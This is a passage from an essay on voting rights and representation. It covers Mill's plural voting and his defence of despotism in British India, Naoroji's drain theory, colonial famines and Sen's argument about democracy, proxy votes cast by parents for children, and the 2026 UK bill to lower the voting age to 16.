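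One ground for the scheme was that educated people would judge public questions better. But the American Civil War gave Mill a counterexample. Arlen describes Mill's anger that much of the English upper class, and even some liberals, sided with the slaveholding South, while workers were among the few who did not. Mill blamed an unconscious bias that "made the rich sympathize with the rich", which their extensive schooling had not corrected.

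The other ground was protection against class legislation. Mill's ideal was a Parliament in which labourers and employers each had about half the votes. Suppose there are 100 members, and one in five on each side puts justice before class interest. If labourers and employers have 50 members each, an unfair tax on the rich loses by 40 votes to 60, and so does an unfair law against trade unions. But if labourers elect 80 members, the unfair tax passes with 64 votes.

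Mill therefore held that the people with extra votes, or the class to which most of them belonged, must never be able to outvote everyone else, because they would then pass class legislation of their own. Many of his contemporaries shared this aim. The Spectator of 22 April 1865 claimed that educated Liberals of every shade agreed that no one class should elect a decided majority of the legislature. *Plural voting and popular government in Victorian Britain*, a chapter published in 2026, explains that other Victorians also thought unequal votes consistent with self-government. They wanted Parliament to mirror the classes and interests in society, which equal votes might not achieve.

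The limit means little if most workers have no vote at all. Mill saw this, and wrote in 1859 that plural voting under a narrow franchise would create "an oligarchy within an oligarchy". According to Arlen, Mill became less enthusiastic about plural voting when people began to associate it with extra votes for property owners.

Many scholars have concluded that Mill meant plural voting only to ease the move to universal suffrage. Dale Miller (2015), in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government*, names seven of them and argues against their view. *Considerations* supports Miller. Mill says there that he would defend plural voting even if his best hopes for equal suffrage were certain to come true, because equal votes teach people that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge. Turner notes that Mill was less firm in his *Autobiography*, where he allowed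 that plural voting might be unnecessary once everyone had a good education.

### Whether a smaller vote protects less

Turner explains how Mill could insist on a vote for everyone and still want some people to have several. On this reading, voting has two purposes. One is to inform Parliament of people's interests and how things look from their position. People know these things about themselves better than anyone else does, so everyone needs a vote. The other is to help choose policies, which takes competence, so competent people should have more votes. Turner compares a politically ignorant voter to someone who emails the manager of Manchester United about team selection. The manager can fairly ignore the advice, but a government that never asks people about their interests implies that those interests don't count.

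This is a good interpretation of Mill, but it fits his premise about knowledge better than his premise about motive. One vote may be enough for an MP to learn about a problem, but whether he has a reason to act on it depends on how many votes he could lose.

In the earlier example of the 100 units, suppose there are 80 workers with one vote each, 20 professionals, and a ruler who cares only about votes. If the professionals also have one vote each, the workers get 80 units. If the professionals have four votes each, the most Mill's limit allows, the workers get 50 units, and each professional gets four times as much as each worker. If the workers had no votes, they would get nothing. A smaller vote therefore protects them less than an equal one, but much more than none.

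A minister's attention works differently. In the example of the estate with foul water, the minister had time for two problems, and the water came first if everyone had one vote. The minister would still deal with the water even if people off the estate had seven votes each, because it does so much harm. But if the estate's only problem were a broken playground that did 400 points of harm, the minister would mend it if everyone had one vote and ignore it as soon as people off the estate had two each.

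So a small vote can be enough to stop rulers from overlooking a disaster, but it does less to secure people a fair share of ordinary spending. The Swedish evidence fits this, since taxes rose with the share of foreign voters only where those voters could have changed the result. People with one vote each would change fewer results if their neighbours had five votes each.

Turner suggests that Mill was not troubled that other people's extra votes could outweigh a single vote, since the people with one vote would be the vast majority. Their numbers would protect workers as a class, but not a few hundred farm labourers whose problems other workers do not share. Proportional representation would have helped those labourers combine their votes with those of labourers elsewhere.

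The protective argument requires that everyone have a vote. It also gives some support to equal votes, because each extra vote for one person weakens the protection of others. Mill could accept that weaker protection only if the educated used their extra votes for everyone's benefit, and his limit on those votes shows that he did not entirely trust them to do so.

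## Mill's defence of despotism in British India

The largest group of people Mill would have left without a vote lived in British India. Under his proposals, a labourer who took poor relief could hope to qualify again in five years, but well over a hundred million Indians had no parliament of their own and no members in the British one. Mill did not want to give them either. In the last chapter of *Considerations* he defended despotic rule over them but also explained in detail why it was dangerous.

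### Mill at East India House

Mill joined the East India Company in 1823, at seventeen, in the London office where his father worked. He never went to India. The office drafted despatches instructing British officials there, and Mill wrote more than 1,700 of them, according to Lal in *Organic Conservatism, Administrative Realism, and the Imperialist Ethos*. For twenty years Mill handled the Company's correspondence about the Indian princes almost alone.

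In 1833 Parliament ended the East India Company's trade and guaranteed its shareholders a fixed dividend out of Indian taxes. The shareholders elected directors, who prepared the instructions to India, but a government minister, the President of the Board of Control, could change or reject them. In 1836, after the Governor-General had decided to spend the money for state-supported Sanskrit and Arabic colleges on English education, Mill drafted a despatch defending support for the colleges, but the President refused to send it.

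In 1857 soldiers of the Bengal army mutinied, and rebellion spread across much of northern India. Lord Palmerston's government then proposed to abolish the Company. Mill wrote the Company's petition in reply, which reached the Commons on 9 February 1858 and the Lords two days later, according to The Victorian Web. He argued that ministers had always had the final say over India, so if it had been badly governed, it made little sense to abolish the Company, which they could overrule, and give them all the power.

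The petition also warned that a council too weak to check the minister would be a "screen" for him. In 1853, an MP quoted in Hansard's *Government of India Bill* had called the Company's directors a screen that hid the real government. In *The East India Company's Charter*, his evidence to a Lords committee in 1852, Mill had said that the minister changed the substance of fewer than one despatch in a hundred. But he admitted that the directors seldom sent up a draft they knew the minister would reject, so the figure is weaker evidence of their independence than it seems.

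Parliament abolished the Company in August 1858, and Mill declined a seat on the council that replaced it. The Company had paid him to defend it, which is a reason to read the petition warily, but he repeated the petition's main arguments in *Considerations* three years later, when he no longer had an employer.

### Peoples Mill thought unready

Mill thought that colonies such as Canada and Australia, whose settlers were mostly of European descent, were fit to govern themselves, but that India was not. He believed another country could legitimately rule a people unfit for self-government if this helped them towards "a higher stage of improvement". He argued that a good native despot was a rare accident, whereas a more civilised nation ought to be able to supply good despots one after another. If its rulers did not even try, he considered them "selfish usurpers".

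This argument assumes a hierarchy of civilisations. Mill ranked peoples from savage through barbarous to civilised, with Britain near the top, and held that those higher up could rule those lower down without their consent. He called India barbarous or semi-barbarous. In his first chapter he claimed, without giving evidence, that "Hindoos" would lie in court to protect a man who had robbed them, and used this as a reason why some peoples needed harsher government.

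Mill did not think the differences between peoples were inborn. Tunick (2006), in *Tolerant Imperialism*, points out that he blamed the poverty of Irish peasants on their system of land tenure and called racial explanations of such things "vulgar". The founder of the Anthropological Society of London attacked him for refusing to believe in inferior races. Lal nevertheless calls the doctrine that civilisations can be ranked in this way openly racist.

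The ranking took no account of what a particular Indian could do. Mill wanted to test each applicant for the vote separately in Britain, but he judged Indians all at once. Yet some of them would easily have passed his test. He told the Lords in 1852 that Indian judges did almost all the work of the lower courts in Bengal and Agra. A deputy tax collector had inherited the principality of Rampur and begun to introduce improvements he had learned in his old job.

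The Lords also asked Mill whether some body in India could at least give an opinion on new laws. He replied that if the government chose its members, Indians would probably not accept them as representatives. That is a good objection to an appointed council, but it is also a reason to let Indians choose the members. Mill instead wanted officials to spend more time talking to "intelligent natives".

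### Who had the ear of the British public

Mill thought that putting India under a minister who answered to Parliament was about the worst way to govern it, though many people in Britain thought this was how to govern it well. Such a minister answered to British voters, who knew little about India and had no reason to learn. They might not notice if the government ruined India, or approve if it governed well. Mill asked his readers to imagine how England would be governed if the English knew and cared no more about their own affairs than about India's.

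Mill thought that when the voters did take an interest in India, they usually did harm. Many of them wanted government schools there to offer Bible lessons to any pupil whose parents agreed, which seemed fair in England. Mill expected Indian parents to assume that the government would pay for such lessons only if it wanted to convert their children. He pointed out that English Protestants would not readily send a child to a Catholic seminary, whatever the priests promised. He was applying to India his earlier argument that rulers see the interests of people without a vote "with very different eyes" from their own.

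English settlers in India had more influence in Britain than any Indian peasant, because they had friends at home, newspapers that would print their complaints, and the same language and ideas as the voters. Mill thought they needed restraining more than anyone, because many treated Indians as "mere dirt under their feet" and sincerely felt injured when the law protected an Indian against them. In an earlier article he had defended the Black Act, as its opponents called it, which was a step towards putting Europeans and Indians under the same courts. He called the settlers who fought it "a handful of foreigners attempting to make themselves a privileged oligarchy".

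Ministers usually found it safer to give way to the settlers than to defend the Indians. Some rich Indians, such as a deposed prince or landholders who wanted the state to give up its claim to rent, also had no difficulty finding advocates in Parliament. But "the silent myriads obtain none", Mill wrote, meaning the peasants who paid those landholders.

Mill concluded that responsibility to the governed is the greatest security for good government, but that responsibility to somebody else is "as likely to produce evil as good". A letting agent, for example, answers to the landlord. If the landlord checks the accounts every week and dismisses agents who overspend, the agent spends more carefully, but the tenants may wait longer for a new boiler. Closer supervision makes an agent serve the supervisor better, and the same would be true of an AI system that answered only to its developer.

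Mill accepted that Parliament did some good. He thought officials took more care when they might have to defend themselves in public, and that one or two well-informed critics might form an opinion worth having, even if everyone else's was worthless.

### A body with no other duty

Mill's remedy was a permanent body of specialists that would stand between the minister and India, as the Company had. It would propose measures and the minister could only veto them. The body would have "no duty to perform except to the governed", and its members would keep their places when a British government fell. Most would have worked in India for years, and their reputations would depend on how well the country was run.

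In 1852 Mill explained why he thought the Company's arrangements worked. Officials wrote down every act and the reasons for it, and sent the papers to London for review. The directors could not force the minister to agree, so they had to find good arguments. Young men went out to India as candidates, with no particular post, and by the time one of them was ready for high office, the director who had nominated him had usually retired. The Governor-General came from a different class and had no relations in the service to promote. Few people therefore gained by giving an important job to somebody unfit for it.

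When the Lords asked Mill whether the directors represented the people of India, he said, "Certainly not." He also admitted that it was almost impossible to set up a body in one country with a strong interest in governing another well, and said the best substitute was a body with "the least possible interest in bad government".

A guardian is more reliable if neglect harms it too, if it has little to gain from neglect, and if someone can penalise it. The East India Company, the body Mill defended, meets only the condition about gain. Its shareholders' dividend was fixed, so they received no more when officials took more from the peasants and no less when a harvest failed. The minister and Parliament could penalise the directors, but Mill had just explained why neither could judge what the directors did.

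The example of the 100 units shows what such a body can achieve. As before, 60 people have votes and 40 do not, and the ruler has a small amount of good will (0.1) towards each person. Suppose the ruler can now also keep some of the money, for salaries or comfort, and gives its own benefit a weight of 10. A minister who answers to the 60 voters gives their interests a weight of 66, those of the other 40 a weight of 4, and his own a weight of 10, so the 40 get 4/80 of the money, or 5 units. An independent body ignores votes, so the weights become 6, 4 and 10.

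| Who rules | Weight on the ruler's own benefit | Units for the 40 if good will is 0.1 | Units for the 40 if good will is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister who answers to the 60 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 |
| An independent body | 10 | 20 | 3.6 |
| An independent body | 1 | 36.4 | 20 |
| A minister who answers to all 100 | 10 | 36.7 | 36.4 |

Under Mill's remedy, the 40 people get almost as much as they would with votes if the independent body has very little to gain for itself, because nobody else's votes count against them. But when good will falls to a tenth of what it was, their share under the independent body drops from 36.4 units to 20, while with votes it hardly changes. The remedy removes the competing motives but leaves the people dependent on the officials' consciences, and they can do nothing if those consciences weaken.

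Foreigners also could not easily understand the people they governed. Mill says that they "do not feel with the people" and have to learn slowly what any sensible native knows by instinct. *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (Chiu and Taylor, 2011) retells his account of what happened in Bengal. The Company's officials wanted to protect farmers from arbitrary increases in the land tax, but they mistook the zamindars, a hereditary class of rent collectors, for landowners like the English gentry and gave them the land. Mill wrote that the officials flattered themselves that they had created English landlords, but found they had created Irish ones, who did nothing for their estates.

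Chiu and Taylor also ask why a democratic country would leave such a body alone. Voters who want converts, or settlers who want cheap land, have reason to abolish it, and Parliament had already done so by the time Mill published his defence.

### The dispute over consistency

Mill's claim that people without power are always in danger is formally consistent with his denial of power to a whole country, though the two seem to conflict. His argument lets rulers exclude people to prevent a greater evil, and he thought self-government in India would be a greater evil. In *On Liberty* (1859) he had likewise said that his principle of liberty did not apply to children or to "backward states of society".

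Tunick argues that the despotism Mill defended was also milder than the word suggests, and calls it "tolerant imperialism". Mill would let Britain rule Indians without their consent, but not punish them arbitrarily or force them to become English. When Governor Eyre of Jamaica put down an uprising in 1865 with floggings and executions, Mill campaigned against him. Tunick also quotes Mill's view that governments remain very imperfect until everyone who must obey the laws has "a voice, or the prospect of a voice" in making them.

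Chiu and Taylor emphasise that Mill wanted the despotism to end itself. They reconstruct the steps from *Considerations* and his *Principles of Political Economy*. The despot first teaches people to obey laws and work steadily. Then he gives peasants secure tenure at a fixed rent, so that they gain by planning ahead. He encourages them to resist local tyrants, and they come to think of themselves as members of a nation. He calls together their representatives to advise him, who eventually govern without him.

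This is a fuller theory than some critics have found in Mill. According to Chiu and Taylor, Jennifer Pitts, in *A Turn to Empire* (2005), saw only a rough contrast between barbarian and civilised societies, and Karuna Mantena (2007) held that Mill never explained in any detail how rulers would educate their subjects. Chiu and Taylor are more convincing, because Mill's books do set out the steps. But they also find a serious gap in the theory, because nothing in it gives a foreign despot a reason to finish educating his subjects. Mill hints that a king may empower his people by accident, when he needs their help against his nobles. For a foreign ruler, Mill relies mostly on duty and the fear of being called a usurper.

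The despot also decides when his subjects are ready to govern themselves. In 1852 Mill told the Lords that Indians could in time fill many of the higher civil posts, but that Britain would lose India if it let them control the army. He thought British rule might last until Indians could run "the same system of Government without our assistance", but he gave no date for this and no test by which they could show they were ready. Mill would have objected to a husband who promised his wife the vote as soon as he judged her fit for it. Chiu and Taylor make a similar comparison, and note that husbands at least tend to have some affection for their wives.

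Uday Mehta makes a deeper criticism in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), arguing that Mill put progress above consent and treated Indians like children, without seeing that they already had a complete way of life. Tunick replies with examples of Mill's respect for Indian customs, but accepts that Mill would not yet give Indians a voice in their own government. This concession matters more to the protective argument than the examples do, because a ruler who tolerates people's customs can stop tolerating them, and Indians could not have voted him out.

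Lederman claims that Mill also regarded the British working class as barbaric. If he did, barbarism cannot explain why he would let British workers earn a vote by copying out a sentence but offered no Indian the same chance. This makes it harder to defend Mill by saying that his argument applies only to civilised peoples.

Pitts also says that Mill avoided the question of whether colonial rule is by nature prone to abuse. That is not quite fair, because chapter 18 describes the abuses at length, but Mill did avoid the conclusion. He needed to show that Indians would be worse off governing themselves than under people who were free to neglect them. Instead he mostly compared British officials with the worst Indian princes, which shows at best that one despotism was better than another.

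Indian nationalists used Mill's argument against British rule. In 1915 the Indian National Party's *British Rule in India Condemned by the British Themselves* opened by quoting Mill's claim in chapter 18 that "government of one people by another does not and can not exist".

### Naoroji and the drain of wealth

Dadabhai Naoroji, a businessman and politician from Bombay, judged British rule by its results in *The Benefits of British Rule*, an 1871 talk that listed credits and debits. He gave the British credit for ending the burning of widows, for schools, and for famine relief. He counted India's growing poverty as a debit. He said Indians called the system "the knife of sugar" because it was smooth and sweet but still a knife. "Our great misfortune is that you do not know our wants," he told his British audience, and he was sure that they would do justice once they knew.

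Naoroji's explanation for the poverty became known as the drain theory. Indian taxes paid for the costs of governing India from London and for British officials, who sent their savings home and later drew their pensions there. India had to export goods to cover these payments and got nothing back for them. A tax collector in Bombay might spend part of his salary on cloth from a local weaver, but if he retired to Cheltenham, he spent his pension in English shops.

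This weakens Mill's claim that the experts had almost no interests of their own. He thought India could not do without the trained British service, but that service was a large part of the expense, and its members had a strong reason to believe that Indians were not yet ready to replace them. Mill wanted Indians to have any post they were fit for, but he accepted that in practice the senior service would exclude them until their "character" improved. The British decided whether it had improved enough.

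Naoroji blamed "European greed", and socialists took up his theory, but he did not oppose trade. The 1991 Project (2022) describes how he ran a firm in the City of London that imported Indian cotton and exported British machinery to Indian mills.

The Spectator (1902) objected that much of the supposed drain was interest on British money invested in railways and tea gardens. If a railway earns India more than the interest on its loan, the loan has made India richer, so Naoroji's totals probably include payments that did India no harm. But the reviewer accepted a recent commission's finding that India had paid too large a share of the costs of the empire as a whole. Dulany had warned of this in 1765, when he pointed out that taxing the colonies could save British voters money.

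The reviewer credited British officials who had spent their lives in India's service with correcting this overcharge. If he was right, they acted as India's champions, as Mill had said they would. But they took decades to do it, and Indian taxpayers had no way to hurry them.

In 1892 the voters of Central Finsbury, in London, elected Naoroji to the Commons, where he could speak about India's wants from his own knowledge. His position was much like Mill's when Mill spoke for women, because the people he spoke for could not vote for him. They could not help him keep his seat, which he lost in 1895.

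### Orissa and the politics of famine

Famine tests rulers severely because it usually kills poor people, while people who are not poor decide what to do. In 1865 the rice harvest failed in Orissa, a province on India's east coast. The Spectator's *The Famine in Orissa* records that officers there began to expect a famine that October. A district official named Barlow warned his superiors that the crop was less than an eighth of the usual amount and asked them to reduce the rents. About a million people died over the next year or so. The Spectator told its readers to imagine a quarter of Scotland starving to death, and said that Parliament was as responsible for Orissa as it was for Scotland.

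Someone with local knowledge had passed it on in time, as Mill's system required, but his superiors did too little with it. According to The Spectator of 10 August 1867, Lord Cranborne told the Commons that officials in Bengal had made a "fetish" of political economy. They trusted merchants to bring in grain once prices rose. By the time it was clear that the merchants would not bring enough, the monsoon had made it very hard to land supplies on the coast. Cranborne shared some of the responsibility, since he had been Secretary of State for India during part of the famine. In February 1867, according to Hansard, he told MPs that the famine had greatly decreased.

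His successor, Sir Stafford Northcote, said that he might have had to recall Sir Cecil Beadon, the head of the Bengal government, if Beadon had still been in office. Parliament did look into the disaster, and many MPs thought Northcote's criticism too mild, but by then the deaths had already happened and Beadon, the man most responsible, had left his post.

Mill might have answered that Parliament had abolished the Company by then, but Beadon had joined the Bengal service in the Company's time and worked his way up, just as Mill recommended. The Company's own record was no better in its trading days. Tunick cites historians who say its rice monopolies contributed to the Bengal famine of 1770, which killed about a third of the population.

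British officials could prevent a famine when they chose to. When crops failed in Bihar in 1873–74, Sir Richard Temple imported huge quantities of rice from Burma, and very few people died. His superiors complained about the cost. Three years later, in a much larger famine in the south and west, Temple cut the rations on relief works to save money, and more than five million people died. He already knew how to save lives, but he answered to people who wanted to spend less, which makes this a clear example of what Mill meant by a lack of security.

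The economist Amartya Sen, who lived through the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child, made the best-known argument that votes prevent such disasters. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he claimed that no famine has ever happened in a functioning democracy. Famines are fairly cheap to stop, he argued, because they usually threaten only a small part of the population, and a government can save most of those people by paying them for public work so they can buy food. Rulers learn from a free press that people are going hungry, and those who face an election risk losing it if they do nothing. This argument applies Mill's two premises, about knowledge and motive, to famine.

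India's history is Sen's best evidence. Two to three million people died in Bengal in 1943, and India has had no famine on that scale since it became independent in 1947 and gave all adults the vote. The comparison is imperfect, since Bengal had an elected ministry in 1943, although most adults could not vote and Britain controlled the shipping. Independent India also had better transport and no war on its border with Burma. Ireland elected more than a hundred members of Parliament in the 1840s, yet about a million of its people died in the famine there. But few of the people who starved could vote, and the Irish members were a small minority in Parliament.

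Critics such as Olivier Rubin point to deaths from hunger in Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. Defenders of Sen can reply that far fewer people died than in the great colonial famines, or that these governments were not fully democratic. The second reply risks making Sen's claim impossible to disprove, if a country counts as a functioning democracy only when it has no famines. Alex de Waal argued in *Famine Crimes* (1997) that elections are not enough, and that governments act when people have come to treat famine as a political scandal. These objections leave a weaker version of Sen's claim, that elected governments seem much less likely to let famines kill people by the million, though they do not always prevent smaller ones.

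Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's everyday death rate, which was higher than China's, caused more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine of 1958–61, the worst of the twentieth century. India's poor had votes throughout, but their governments responded to crises that everyone could see and left millions of children underfed in ordinary years.

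## Votes cast on behalf of children and others who cannot vote

The children who went hungry in independent India had no votes, and most were too young to have used them. Mill wanted the franchise open to "all persons of full age" who met his conditions, and he never suggested including children. Yet his argument applies to a baby at least as well as to a weaver. An MP risks nothing by ignoring a baby, and she cannot tell him what she needs. She also cannot use the remedy Mill proposed, which was the vote.

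Children, some adults with severe cognitive disabilities, animals and people not yet born cannot vote, so somebody else has to defend their interests. James Mill thought parents' own votes protected children well enough, and the fall in child deaths after American women gained the vote shows that such votes can do a lot to protect them. Other writers think a parent should cast a separate vote on behalf of each child.

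A vote cast on behalf of a young child would be an unusual kind of proxy vote. In Britain, a voter who will be away on polling day can appoint a proxy, tell the proxy which candidate to vote for, and choose someone else next time, whereas a two-year-old cannot do any of these things.

### Paul Demeny's scheme

In 1986 Paul Demeny, a Hungarian-born demographer, proposed that parents should vote for their children until the children came of age. His aim, as quoted by Bonatti and Lorenzetti, was to "make the political system more responsive to the young generation's interests". He also hoped the change would raise low birth rates, because he expected governments to do more for families if parents had more votes.

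In a group of 100 adults where 30 are parents with 50 children between them, the parents now cast 30% of the votes. With an extra vote for each child, they would cast 80 out of 150, or 53%, and could outvote everyone else if they agreed. If each child counted for half a vote, the parents' share would be 44%. If each mother got one extra vote however many children she had, and 15 of the parents were mothers, it would be 39%.

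*Give Parents the Vote* (Kleinfeld and Sachs, 2025) puts children at about 23% of Americans and the parents who live with them at 19%. These parents make up about a quarter of American adults, and under Demeny's scheme they would cast about 42% of the votes. Their share would increase less in countries with proportionally fewer children.

When a child has two parents, each could cast half of the child's vote. *Demeny Voting and Its Impact* also describes a version in which fathers vote for their sons and mothers for their daughters. Lehrman and Oliver would let American parents cast proxy votes only in school board elections, where children's interests are most obviously at stake.

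The idea predates Demeny's work. According to The Hub, the French National Assembly endorsed votes for women and children in 1923, though male heads of households would have cast them all. France never put this into practice.

Forty-seven members of Germany's federal parliament, from several parties, asked in 2003 for a right to vote from birth, which parents would exercise. Parliament rejected the motion in 2005, and another in 2008 failed. Opponents argued that the change would breach the constitution's guarantee of equal votes. Hungary's governing party considered an extra vote for mothers while writing a new constitution in 2011, but dropped the idea after most people who answered a government questionnaire opposed it.

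Japan has a stronger reason than most countries to consider votes cast on behalf of children, since fewer than one person in eight there is under 15. Its support for families in the 1990s was the second lowest in a comparison of 22 countries cited in *Evidence on Japanese Attitude to Demeny Voting* (Vaithianathan, Aoki and Sbai, 2013). In 2024 the governor of Osaka, Hirofumi Yoshimura, called for votes from birth, but Japan has not adopted them.

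### The case for parents' votes

Kleinfeld and Sachs, two American law professors, argue that children are citizens like any others, and that the only good reason for denying them a vote is that they cannot use it sensibly. In other matters, the law deals with this by letting parents act for their children, such as by consenting to operations, choosing schools and bringing lawsuits. If nobody could sue on behalf of an injured child, she would have to hope that a public prosecutor took an interest in her case. Kleinfeld and Sachs think she is in much the same position at elections.

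Kleinfeld and Sachs also point out that American children already affect elections, because states draw electoral districts by total population. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents, including 4,000 children in the first and 1,000 in the second. Each district elects one member, so 6,000 adults in the first have as much power as 9,000 in the second. Children therefore increase the power of the adults around them, including adults who have no children and no particular reason to care about the schools. They compare this to the virtual representation of the American colonists in Parliament.

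The main example given of this neglect of children is the Covid pandemic, when bars and restaurants reopened while schools stayed closed, even after it was clear that the closures were harming children. This is suggestive, but politicians were also dealing with frightened teachers and parents, and many parents wanted the schools to stay shut, so it isn't obvious that giving parents more votes would have reopened schools sooner.

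Robert Bennett, another law professor, doubted that extra votes for parents would change much, since parents are already numerous enough for politicians to court them. Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that a politician has twice as much reason to please a family with four votes as a family with two. Their reply holds in most models of electoral competition, as long as the family might change its vote. If the family always votes for the same party, that party can take the extra votes for granted.

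### Whether parents would vote for their children's benefit

No country elects its parliament in this way, so no election results show how parents would use the votes. In *Enfranchising children through proxy voting*, Rizzolli, Trombetta and colleagues use a probabilistic voting model to predict that the scheme would lead to more births and more spending on education. The prediction depends on how closely parents' political interests match their children's, which critics dispute.

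The earlier example can show how much this matters. Suppose a ruler who cares only about votes divides the 100 units of money among 70 adults without children, 30 parents and 50 children. The parents judge the ruler half by what they get and half by what their children get. Before the reform, the ruler therefore gives the children 15 units to win their parents' votes. The table shows what the children's own votes might add.

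| How parents use the children's votes | Units for adults without children | Units for parents | Units for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children have no votes | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Entirely for themselves | 46.7 | 43.3 | 10 |
| As they use their own | 46.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Entirely for their children | 46.7 | 10 | 43.3 |

If parents use the new votes only for themselves, children end up with less than before, because those votes draw money away from them as well as from adults without children. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld made a similar prediction, that the main gains would go to people between 30 and 50 and have nothing to do with children. But in this example, children gain as long as more than 15% of the influence of their votes is used for their benefit. Most parents would surely meet that threshold on matters where they understand what their children need.

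Parents who love their children may still vote from habit. Kleinfeld and Sachs accept that a parent who has always voted Democrat or Republican will probably cast the child's vote for the same party as their own. But they argue that a parent still knows more about the child's life than a stranger does. For example, a parent who moves house for a supposedly good school may find out that it is badly run.

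Some evidence suggests that having children changes how people vote, but it comes from studies of politicians. In 2008 the economist Ebonya Washington found that, among American congressmen with the same number of children, those with more daughters took more liberal positions, especially on abortion and contraception. Researchers studying later Congresses did not find this effect. Even if the effect is real, it concerns issues on which a father had little to lose by siding with his daughter.

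The case is harder when parents gain from the neglect of their children's interests. In Mill's time many poor families needed the wages their children earned, so parents might well have used their children's votes against laws that limited child labour. Mill supported such laws, writing that for children freedom of contract was "but another word for freedom of coercion". Today parents might vote for cash payments to themselves over better schools, or against stricter laws on how they punish their children.

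Nobody could penalise a parent for misusing a child's vote, because the ballot is secret. A court can remove a child from parents who starve her, but it cannot find out how they voted. Rutherford (1998), in *One Child, One Vote*, wanted a child's proxy to be accountable to the child "either emotionally or legally". Emotional accountability may work quite well with a fifteen-year-old who reads the news and argues with her parents, but it does not work with a baby.

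Kleinfeld and Sachs admit that the law can supervise a guardian's handling of money more easily than a guardian's vote. They call the difference minor, but by Mill's argument it is serious. Most parents suffer when their children suffer, which makes them better guardians than a husband was of his wife's wages or a minister was of India. But the few bad parents would gain votes without their children becoming any more secure.

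### Whether extra votes for parents are fair

Tom Ginsburg, a legal scholar, objects that extra votes for people with families weaken the political rights of people who choose not to have a family. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that a family of six contains more people than a family of two, so it should have more votes. They argue that adults without children have no right to win elections merely because the children on the other side do not count.

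This answer works if the extra votes really are the children's. If parents use them for themselves, as in the second row of the table, Ginsburg is right, and the scheme is a form of plural voting. It would also break Mill's limit on extra votes, since the parents in the example hold 53% of the votes and could outvote everyone else.

Some children would gain nothing from Kleinfeld and Sachs's proposal, because a parent could cast a proxy vote only if the parent could vote too. A foreign resident, for example, could not vote for a child who was a citizen. Kleinfeld and Sachs accept that others may reasonably disagree with this restriction, and Mill's argument gives a strong reason to do so. Rulers are already more likely to neglect the children of foreign parents than other children, because nobody in the household has a vote. These children would lose further ground if every other child gained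 one.

Teenagers raise a different problem, since they may have political opinions that their parents reject. Kleinfeld and Sachs say that parents already decide what is good for their children in religion and schooling, and that the law has to draw a line somewhere. They would let a parent ask for a separate ballot and mark it as the teenager wished, but the parent would decide whether to do so.

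Two other law professors replied to Kleinfeld and Sachs that someone other than parents should have the votes. Stephanopoulos (2025), in *Give Young Adults The Vote*, argues that young adults resemble children politically much more than parents do, since young adults and children are both quite liberal at present. Fishkin (2025), in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, holds that every voter is entitled to an equal vote, and that high school students can vote as competently as young adults. In *What is Voting For* (2025), Kleinfeld and Sachs trace the dispute to whether parents are the right people to represent their children politically.

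Stephanopoulos's measure concerns preferences, while Kleinfeld and Sachs focus mainly on interests. A childless 22-year-old may share a 17-year-old's opinions about climate change. But a three-year-old has no opinions about nursery inspections, and the parent who takes her to nursery is the person most likely to have noticed that it is unsafe.

### Votes for children themselves

The American scholar John Wall would give everyone a vote from birth, which a parent would cast until the child chose to claim it, at any age. A teenager who disagreed with her parents could take the vote away from them, giving her real power over her proxy, which she lacks under Demeny's scheme. But this would protect her only once she was old enough to want the vote and confident enough to ask for it, and a child with domineering parents may not dare.

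David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, proposed in 2018 that children should vote from the age of six. He argued that ageing populations have tilted democracies against the young, and that we do not take the vote away from adults who know nothing about politics. Children of six are already at school, where they could learn about elections and vote.

Voters in Ferejohn's model need only know how well off they are and whom to blame. A six-year-old knows that the swings are broken, but probably not that the council is responsible for them. She is also unlikely to notice that the government has stopped training enough children's doctors. If six-year-olds could vote, politicians would have more reason to mend swings than to train doctors. Young children might also vote as their parents told them to, which would be close to Demeny's scheme.

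Countries have more experience with lowering the voting age by a few years. India cut it from 21 to 18 in 1988, which made nearly 50 million more people eligible to vote. Apoorva Lal (2021), in *Political Consequences of Lowering the Voting Age*, compared constituencies with younger and older populations in the same state. After the change, the numbers of registered voters and of people who voted did not clearly grow more in the younger constituencies, and sitting members were no easier to defeat.

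Lal suggests that parties correctly expected the young not to vote and so had no reason to offer them anything, which gave the young less reason to vote. He notes that no movement had organised them the way suffrage societies had organised American women. But he did not measure government policy. Comparing constituencies would also miss anything that parties offered to young people everywhere, and the number of young people may have varied too little between constituencies to reveal a small effect.

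Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) reports that people who gained the vote at 16 or 17 in Austria, Scotland and Germany were more likely to keep voting in their twenties than people who first voted at 18. The society campaigns for votes at 16, but it offers a plausible explanation, which is that most 16-year-olds still live at home and go to school, while many 18-year-olds have just moved. Only 60% of Britons aged 18 and 19 are on the electoral register, compared with 96% of those aged 65 and over.

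These findings are about turnout, and there is much less evidence about what governments did for 16-year-olds once they could vote. Scotland has since given everyone under 22 free bus travel, but that includes ten-year-olds, who still have no vote. There is more useful evidence from the United States that letting young people register early led states to spend more on education, although it concerns people who would soon be 18.

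### The voting age in Britain

In early December 2026, people had to be 18 to vote for the House of Commons but could vote at 16 in some other elections. According to a minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Representation of the People Bill*, Scotland let 16-year-olds vote in its 2014 independence referendum and then in all its devolved elections. Wales did the same for its parliament in 2020 and for its local councils in 2021.

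The UK government introduced a bill in February 2026 to make the voting age 16 for every election in the United Kingdom. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) explains that young people could register from 14 to be ready to vote at 16. Children in local authority care could register through a connection with the area responsible for them, even if they lived elsewhere.

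The Representation of the People Bill passed the Commons in September. Llewelyn's *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* (2026) reports that opponents in the Lords accused the government of "gerrymandering the franchise". UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) lists peers' amendments to keep the voting age at 18, set it at 17, or hold a referendum on the change. The Lords were still examining the bill in committee on 24 November, according to British Overseas Voters Forum's *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026), and it had further stages ahead. In *The Representation of the People Bill* (2026), SPICe Spotlight expects it to become law before the next general election, which must take place by 15 August 2029.

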